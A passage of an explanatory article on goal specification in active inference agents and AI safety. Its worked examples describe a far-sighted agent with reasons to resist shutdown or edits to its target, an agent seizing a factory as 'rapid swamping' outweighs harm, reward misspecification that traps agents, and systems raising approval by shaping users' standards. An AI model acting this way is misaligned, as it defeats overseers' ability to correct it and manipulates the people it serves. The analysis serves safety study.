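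The usual repair is to replace the zero with a tiny positive number, or *floor*, which then determines how bad the outcome is. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁶, certain harm carries a penalty of 36.8 nats and a 1% chance of it carries 0.37, which is less than the value of learning how a coin landed. The floor therefore sets how much information is enough to outweigh a given risk of harm, though the designer may think of it as a technical detail. In the experiments of Nuijten and de Vries, a floor of 0.001 in the reward formula gives the goal its 6.9-nat advantage.

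Another approach keeps the limit out of the target. *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) simulated a drone that has to stay above a height of 1 in gusty wind. One agent had an ordinary target, a bell curve centred on a height of 2 with 1% of its probability below 1. The other had a *chance constraint*, which requires the agent's forecast to put no more than 1% of its probability below 1.

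Over 10,000 simulated flights, the agent with the ordinary target fell below a height of 1 more than 1% of the time, and it steered back down whenever it rose above 2. The agent with the constraint mostly stayed within the limit and did nothing once it was high enough. The target specifies where the drone should be but doesn't change how much the wind moves it. In wind as variable as the simulated gusts, an agent that aims for 2 will fall below 1 about 1.3% of the time, though its target allows only 1%. It has to aim for about 2.04 to keep the chance at 1%.

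The constraint acts on the forecast, so it can express the upper limit that a target distribution cannot, but it is only as good as the agent's model of the wind. It also competes with other goals. When van de Laar and colleagues added a penalty for effort, the drone took longer to return to a safe height. Their planning objective contained no information terms, so the experiment does not show how an agent that also seeks information would behave under such a constraint.

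### Nearly flat targets

With a flat target over observations, every plan has the same pragmatic value, so expected free energy ranks plans only by how much information they are expected to provide. *Exploring and Learning Structure* (2024) uses this to make a simulated agent explore. Without a clear preference, the agent heads for places it knows it can reach but whose contents it cannot yet predict.

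In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, an almost flat target has nearly the opposite effect. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Every step uses one unit of energy. Either food source may be empty, and the agent can find out only by standing on it. All combinations of position and energy have the same probability under the target, except that running out of energy has a probability of 10⁻⁶.

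When the agent chose its actions almost deterministically, it spent 99.8% of its time at one food source, visited a median of six cells and survived for 4,883 steps on average. With much lower precision, it roamed over 22 or 23 of the 25 cells but survived for only 539 steps. The designers gave the agent no preference for the corners, but both remaining parts of the score favour them, because food keeps the agent away from the one outcome it should avoid and its observations are reliable only at a food source. The authors expect an agent like this to explore more widely in an environment with more to find out.

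The target's single preference, for staying alive, also proved hard to set. Giving death a probability of 10⁻⁶ adds a penalty of 13.8 nats per step. Because a dead agent stays dead and the penalty is multiplied by a further 0.99 at each later step, the total penalty for death should be 13.8/0.01, or about 1,382 nats. With that value, the agent lived long but became so cautious that it hardly explored. The main results therefore use a total of 100 nats, which corresponds to 1 nat per step, or a probability of 0.37 where any living state counts as 1. In the agent's score, death is thus a one-in-a-million outcome at the step when it happens but a fairly acceptable one at every later step.

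When the cost was also tested at zero, the agent rated being close to starvation above being well fed unless the precision was high. The paper describes it as "rewarded for starving". This is likely because every further step of life adds some ambiguity to the score, whereas death adds nothing. The agent had a reason to starve, even though the target gave starvation a probability of one in a million, because the score did not count what came afterwards.

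## Does stating goals as target distributions make AI systems safer?

An AI system is *misaligned* if its goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable from a human perspective, an idea that appears in several competing definitions (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). Supporters of active inference argue that target distributions make misalignment easier to prevent, because people can read and edit an agent's goals separately from its model of the world. They also expect an agent that works with probabilities throughout to be more cautious. The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the target, and a small mistake in it can have large consequences.

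### Goals that people can read and edit

When a neural network learns to act directly from reward, the same weights encode its knowledge and its goals, so an auditor has to infer the goals from behaviour. A discrete active inference agent stores its knowledge and goals in separate tables. Wilson and colleagues describe a chain from the agent's beliefs, through its preferences and expected free energy, to its choice of action, and an observer can inspect every link. They argue that any unexpected behaviour comes from the agent's beliefs, its preferences or the assumptions of its model, because the decision rule never varies.

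Stating goals as a target distribution helps more with explaining an action afterwards than with predicting it. Someone who read the lamp agent's target of 0.8 for green would be unlikely to guess that the agent is indifferent between a certain green light and a 50% chance of one. An auditor would have to work through the whole calculation, including the information terms, to find this out. The decision rule can also cause a bad choice even when the beliefs and preferences look sensible, as when an agent prefers a plan it has never tried to one it knows will work.

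Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, doubts that tables of numbers are readable in complex environments and proposes replacing them with ordinary language. A large language model would do the reasoning. Hypotheses about what each state should look like would replace the likelihood matrix, and the target distribution would become a set of value statements such as "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases." To choose a plan, the model would rank the candidates twice in words, once by information gain and pragmatic value and once by risk and ambiguity, and reconsider until the rankings agree. Many such agents would form a hierarchy, with human values at the top and each level passing preferences to the one below.

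Wen calls the work conceptual and reports no experiments. The planned tests use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers from a few examples how to transform a pattern on a grid. The tests would measure how agents respond to human correction during a task and how far their preferences drift from the original constraints.

The design needs such tests. The two forms of expected free energy are the same quantity, so comparing the rankings they produce can expose a slip in the reasoning, but a false belief or a badly worded preference would affect both rankings. The written preferences also have to control what the language model does, and Wen acknowledges that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding statements that have little to do with its behaviour. When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent in Wen's design creates new agents with different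 preferences. Both people and the system itself can therefore change the system's goals, which weakens the assurance that human values reach the lower levels unchanged.

### Caution and uncertainty

*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, by Walters and three co-authors, lists risk aversion and social preferences among the things a target distribution can express. Risk aversion depends on the target's shape. If the target probability of a loss L is proportional to e^(−L), a certain loss of 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10 have the same pragmatic value. If it is proportional to e^(−L²), the certain loss lowers the pragmatic value by 1 nat and the gamble lowers it by 10, so the agent avoids the gamble. To express a social preference, the designer can define the target over outcomes that include what happens to other people.

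A reward function equal to the logarithm of the target distribution expresses both preferences equally well. The extra entropy term in expected free energy can even make a system less cautious. If the target gives harm a small probability, the system may try to cause harm that often instead of treating that probability as a maximum.

Walters and colleagues also say that their framework accounts for uncertainty about the preferences themselves. An ordinary target does not, because a probability of 0.8 for green is part of the goal, not a measure of the designer's confidence that green is right. Suppose an agent does not know whether its operator wants a green lamp or a red one, and the target is equally likely to be 0.98 for green or 0.98 for red. Averaging the two gives 0.5 for each colour, so the agent is indifferent between them and the operator's answer could not improve its pragmatic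 value. An agent that keeps the two possible targets separate has a strong reason to ask, because it expects to lose 1.97 nats if it guesses and only 0.02 if it asks first.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes methods of this second kind called *assistance games*, in which a system has to infer its user's goals while it acts. Researchers developed them for agents with rewards. An active inference agent could use the same idea if its designer added a hidden state for what the user wants and made the target distribution depend on it.

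### Scoring vehicles against a hidden target

A target can also serve as a check on an agent that has other goals or none. Walters and colleagues give the stakeholders' target to a separate program, the *gatekeeper*, which simulates what the agent is about to do and intervenes if the result scores badly against the target. They hide the target from the agent so that the agent has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in it.

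A test of this approach used a simulated highway with 24 vehicles, half of them background traffic. The other twelve started in a "Hotshot" style that tolerates tailgating and aggressive lane changes, and each had a gatekeeper that could switch it to a "Defensive" style. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures of ten steps each and averaged its risk score with those of nearby vehicles. It switched to Defensive when the average rose 10% above a threshold, and back to Hotshot when it fell 10% below.

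The score combined speed, collisions and dangerous closeness to other vehicles into a single loss, which was converted into a target distribution using the usual exponential rule. Walters and colleagues ran 1,200 simulations of up to 80 steps for each of four arrangements: gatekeepers on all twelve vehicles, gatekeepers on four, no gatekeepers with every vehicle Hotshot throughout, and no gatekeepers with every vehicle Defensive throughout.

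With twelve gatekeepers, vehicles crashed about as rarely as Defensive drivers in the first half of the run, but more often than Defensive drivers in the second half. In the first half, they also earned nearly as much reward for speed as Hotshot drivers. Around step 25, their average loss was well below that of either fixed style, although only 10–40% of them were driving defensively for most of the run. Four gatekeepers reduced crashes slightly compared with none. The paper plots the crash rates but doesn't give the numbers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

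The study shows that looking ahead and driving carefully when danger approaches works well if the simulator and the preferences are right, which Walters and colleagues assumed. Hiding the target made no difference here, because the vehicles followed fixed rules and could not have learned to exploit a score. The gatekeepers could also observe everything relevant, so the researchers dropped the entropy and information terms. That left only expected loss, with later steps counting less, so a gatekeeper with an ordinary reward function would have made the same decisions.

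When some information is hidden, they suggest choosing the sign of the information term to suit the task. Where safety is critical, they favour the free energy of the future because it discourages exploration. But a gatekeeper that scores plans this way could also discourage a driver from slowing down to look around a corner.

### The same mistakes under another name

To build their target, Walters and colleagues had to choose a preferred speed, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for driving too close. They then set the threshold for intervention by judgement. Torresan and colleagues and Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, agree that anyone who designs a reward function makes the same kind of choices. Song and colleagues warn that even with one person who has clear, fixed preferences, subtle errors in the specification can lead to unacceptable results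 if a system optimises that specification rigidly.

A recent theorem shows that the error can be subtle. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies designers who reward an *instrumental goal*, which people want only as a means, as well as the *terminal goal*, which they want for its own sake. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains the result with three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward and usually has to wait a long time to leave. It then passes through the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1, to reach the terminal goal, where it gets a large reward M, and returns to the common state. The agent can also stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

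If the terminal reward M is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, an agent that keeps making the round trip earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Staying there then appears to earn 1 per step, while the round trip appears to earn only about 0.21. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any confusion between means and ends, however slight, has this effect if the terminal reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

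An active inference agent makes the same mistake. Let each state's target probability be proportional to the exponential of its reward, and let the agent see the state directly. The table gives its long-run divergence from the target at each step, in nats:

| | Round trip | Stay at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct target | 19.70 | 21.00 |
| Mistaken target | 19.68 | 19.00 |

Lower is better, so the mistake reverses the choice. Both targets give the terminal goal a probability above 0.99999999, but the instrumental goal's probability is 0.8 in a billion under the correct target and 5.6 in a billion under the mistaken one. Someone inspecting the mistaken target would conclude that the agent cares about almost nothing except the terminal goal, but the agent would never return to that goal. Inspecting a target offers little protection when differences this small decide what the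 agent does.

Goal shaping, which helped the agents in the grid experiment, deliberately makes intermediate states goals in themselves. The agent doesn't stop at these states because each intermediate target applies to only one time step. If a designer used the same intermediate targets at every step, the agent could stop halfway.

### Survival and resources

Even a well-chosen target might give an agent dangerous intermediate goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the usual argument, called *instrumental convergence*. A destroyed or disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective, so most objectives give a capable system some reason to stay active. Resources are useful for similar reasons. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only calculates digits of π but could still benefit from unlimited resources and from eliminating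 threats.

One argument holds that active inference is a mathematical statement of this tendency. The theory does not limit the period over which an agent minimises expected free energy, and for an artificial agent it could be indefinite. The agent can always do better by planning further ahead and becoming better able to carry out its plans. Minimising expected free energy over a long horizon would then amount to pursuing survival and resources, whatever the target.

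The lamp agent can test the part about survival. Suppose it has just reset the machine, and an operator is about to switch the agent off. If it stays on, it can reset the machine at every step, at a cost of 0.346 nats each time. If the operator switches it off, nobody looks after the machine, which sooner or later jams for good. The cost of being switched off, measured against the agent's target, depends on how many future steps it counts:

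| Steps counted | Extra expected free energy if switched off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 nats |
| 10 | 2.2 nats |
| 100 | 86 nats |

An agent that plans only one step ahead has little reason to avoid being switched off. If it plans 100 steps ahead, it would accept almost any other penalty to stay on, even though its target mentions only the colour of a lamp. Changing the target can be as bad, judged by the current target, as switching the agent off. For example, if an operator changed the target probability of green to 0.2, the agent would leave the machine jammed in future. A far-sighted agent may therefore have goals that are easy to edit in principle and a reason to prevent the edit.

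Expected free energy alone does not produce self-preservation, which also depends on what the agent's model includes and how the designer defines the horizon. The model must represent the off switch and the effect of a change in the agent's target, which the small models in this literature do not. The score must also count what happens after the agent is gone. If the sum stops at shutdown, switching off the lamp agent lowers its total by 0.346 nats for each remaining step, ignoring novelty, so the agent has a reason to seek shutdown, like the simulated agent that was rewarded for starving.

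A similar calculation applies to acquiring resources. Because risk and ambiguity cannot fall below zero, no quantity of spare parts and better lamps could reduce the agent's expected free energy by more than 0.346 nats per step. Over ten steps, that is at most 3.5 nats, so the agent has little reason to go to extremes. Over 1,000 steps, it is 346 nats. Suppose that seizing a factory would cause a single harmful event with a target probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which carries a penalty of 36.8 nats. If the factory reduced expected free energy to zero at every later step, the total reduction would exceed that penalty after 107 steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* calls the general danger *rapid swamping*, in which an agent values achievable progress on its goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people. A penalty that recurred at every step for as long as the harm lasted would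 not be swamped in this way.

Information gain might add a separate motive to seek power. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, analyse AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. They show that its planning can be expressed as minimising expected free energy, and argue that it seeks power partly for future reward and partly because curiosity leads it to states with many options. Empowerment measures these options as the greatest amount of information the agent's actions can carry about its next observations.

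Wilson and colleagues calculated empowerment in a small T-maze with three actions. At the start it is 1 bit, because the agent cannot predict any difference between the left and right arms. Visiting the cue raises it to 1.58 bits, the maximum, because each action then has a different predictable result. But the agent then gives up all of this control to reach the cheese, the outcome it prefers, where it remains trapped with an empowerment of zero.

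The maze is therefore a counterexample to the idea that minimising expected free energy always means seeking power, though a mild one, because the cheese never runs out and nobody can take it away. An agent that had to protect its food supply would have an ongoing reason to seek control. The argument from long horizons holds for agents that must maintain a preferred outcome against disturbance and are scored on outcomes far into the future, as many useful AI systems would be. Ordinary reward maximisers face the same pressures, so the target distribution neither creates nor removes the problem. Wen, who advocates active inference for safety reasons, also expects the language-based agents to manage resources and preserve themselves, and hopes to contain this by requiring them to state such goals in words.

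### Learning the target from experts

If people cannot write a good target, an agent might learn one by watching someone who already behaves well. Shin and colleagues train a neural network on pairs of successive observations from an expert's runs. Given one observation, the network predicts what the expert will observe next, and the training rule adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the error:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

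L measures how badly the network predicts the expert's next observation, ∇L is its gradient, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The trained network's prediction, C(o_{t+1} | o_t), becomes the target for the next step. The agent's reward is ln C(o_{t+1} | o_t) plus a term for information, and ordinary reinforcement learning finds actions that maximise the total.

A target that depends on the current observation can include intermediate goals without specifying when each should be reached. In the mountain-car problem, the learned target favours backing away from the summit at the right moment. Shin and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of observations per task and averaged their results over 50 runs. The agent learned to reach the summit with the learned target, but learned little with a fixed target centred on the summit. The information term made no significant difference.

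Copying the expert's actions worked about as well as the learned target on the mountain car and better at balancing a pole on a cart. On both tasks, the learned target beat an established method for inferring rewards from behaviour. Shin and colleagues tested only fairly simple environments and report that learning was unstable.

The danger is that the target records what experts do but not why they do it. If drivers exceed the speed limit on 70% of the stretches where they could, the learned target gives speeding a probability of 0.7, and an agent that always takes the best-scoring action will speed every time. The same mechanism can correct less common mistakes, since an error that experts make 30% of the time scores lower than the correct action. The method is also unreliable in situations the experts never met, where the network has to extrapolate what they would have seen next, and safety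 often matters most in these situations.

### Learning the target from experience

An agent can also learn a target without any expert. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, designed an agent that comes to prefer what it has experienced. It first learns a model of its world, which then stays fixed. The agent keeps a count d_i for each state or reward category i, all starting at 1, and after each episode it updates them:

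d_i ← d_i + α × (how often i occurred)

The average target probability of outcome i is its count divided by the total count. To plan, the agent draws a target at random from the range that the counts allow, so its preferences vary at first and become more definite as the counts grow.

When the map in FrozenLake, a grid of ice and holes, never changed, the agents settled in a small area. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they went straight to one of two preferred places, whatever the map looked like. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

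The agents came to prefer grey walls because walls were common, the agents' model had few distinct states, and counts built up quickly, not because walls are valuable. The update rule then reinforces this accidental preference, because an agent that prefers walls looks at them more and adds to their count. A simplified version shows how arbitrary the result can be. An agent starts with one count for walls and one for floor tiles, chooses where to look in proportion to the counts, and adds one to whatever it sees. If its first three looks are at walls, its target for walls is already 0.8. This is *Pólya's urn*, a standard problem in probability. The share of walls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

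Learning preferences from observed outcomes can also make an agent prefer harm. In earlier simulations, Sajid, Ball and colleagues found that agents with learned preferences could seek out the holes in the ice. A designer might start the counts at 9 for a safe outcome and 1 for a harmful one, giving target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Ten harmful outcomes in a row would change these to 0.45 and 0.55, so the agent would prefer harm. Starting at 9,000 and 1,000 would delay the reversal until more than 8,000 harmful outcomes had occurred, but each one would still increase the agent's preference for harm.

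The 2021 paper says that leaving out an external reward removes the designer's only clear way to control the agent, and that the method would be unsuitable for autonomous vehicles unless people supervised the learning of precise preferences.

A safer arrangement keeps the target fixed and lets the agent learn what leads to it. Da Costa and colleagues describe agents that prefer high-reward observations and learn from experience which states produce them. Experience changes the likelihood matrix but not the preference. This can still fail if the agent misjudges which state it is in, because it then credits the reward to the wrong state.

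### Learning from human feedback

People can also supervise the learning by choosing the better of two short stretches of behaviour, as in the method Van Roy describes. The program assumes that the probability of each choice depends on the difference in total reward between the stretches, and finds the reward function that best explains the choices. But people also judge a stretch by where it is leading. If neither of two paths reaches a treasure, they prefer the one that ends closer to it, and the program may assign reward to getting closer in itself. In an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained this way climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stalled at the top. A proposed repair adds the estimated value of the final position to each stretch's score, so that the program can attribute the preference to future prospects.

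The people being consulted may also change their minds. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods for treating human preferences as uniform and static. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system may satisfy expressed preferences by shaping what people want. An active inference agent whose target gives a high probability to "the user approves" could do the same, because lowering the user's standards raises approval as effectively as doing better work. Changing the user's standards in this way would resemble tampering with a sensor.

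Training on this kind of feedback connects deployed language models mathematically to target distributions. Developers often train a model π to earn a high reward r from a system that predicts human ratings, with a penalty for straying from the starting model π₀. The objective is E[r] − β KL[π ‖ π₀], where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the target distribution C is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β), the objective equals −β KL[π ‖ C] plus a constant, so the best possible model reproduces C exactly. Suppose the starting model gives a flawed answer 90% of the time and a good one 10%, and the good one earns 1 more unit of reward. At β = 0.5, the optimal model still gives the flawed answer 55% of the time, and getting that below 1% requires a β under about 0.15. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit makes a broader comparison, describing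 the first stage of language-model training as an odd special case of active inference in which the system receives inputs but does not act. Language models trained with the reward objective differ from active inference agents in several ways. C covers the model's own text, whereas an active inference agent's target covers what happens to it or to the world, and the training objective contains no reward for information. Once trained, the model also does not choose each answer by comparing forecasts with C. Kulveit's main distinction is that language models lack a fast loop between acting and perceiving the result. Language models that work as agents now have part of that loop, since they read the results of their actions during a task, but they usually do not update their weights from those results as they go.
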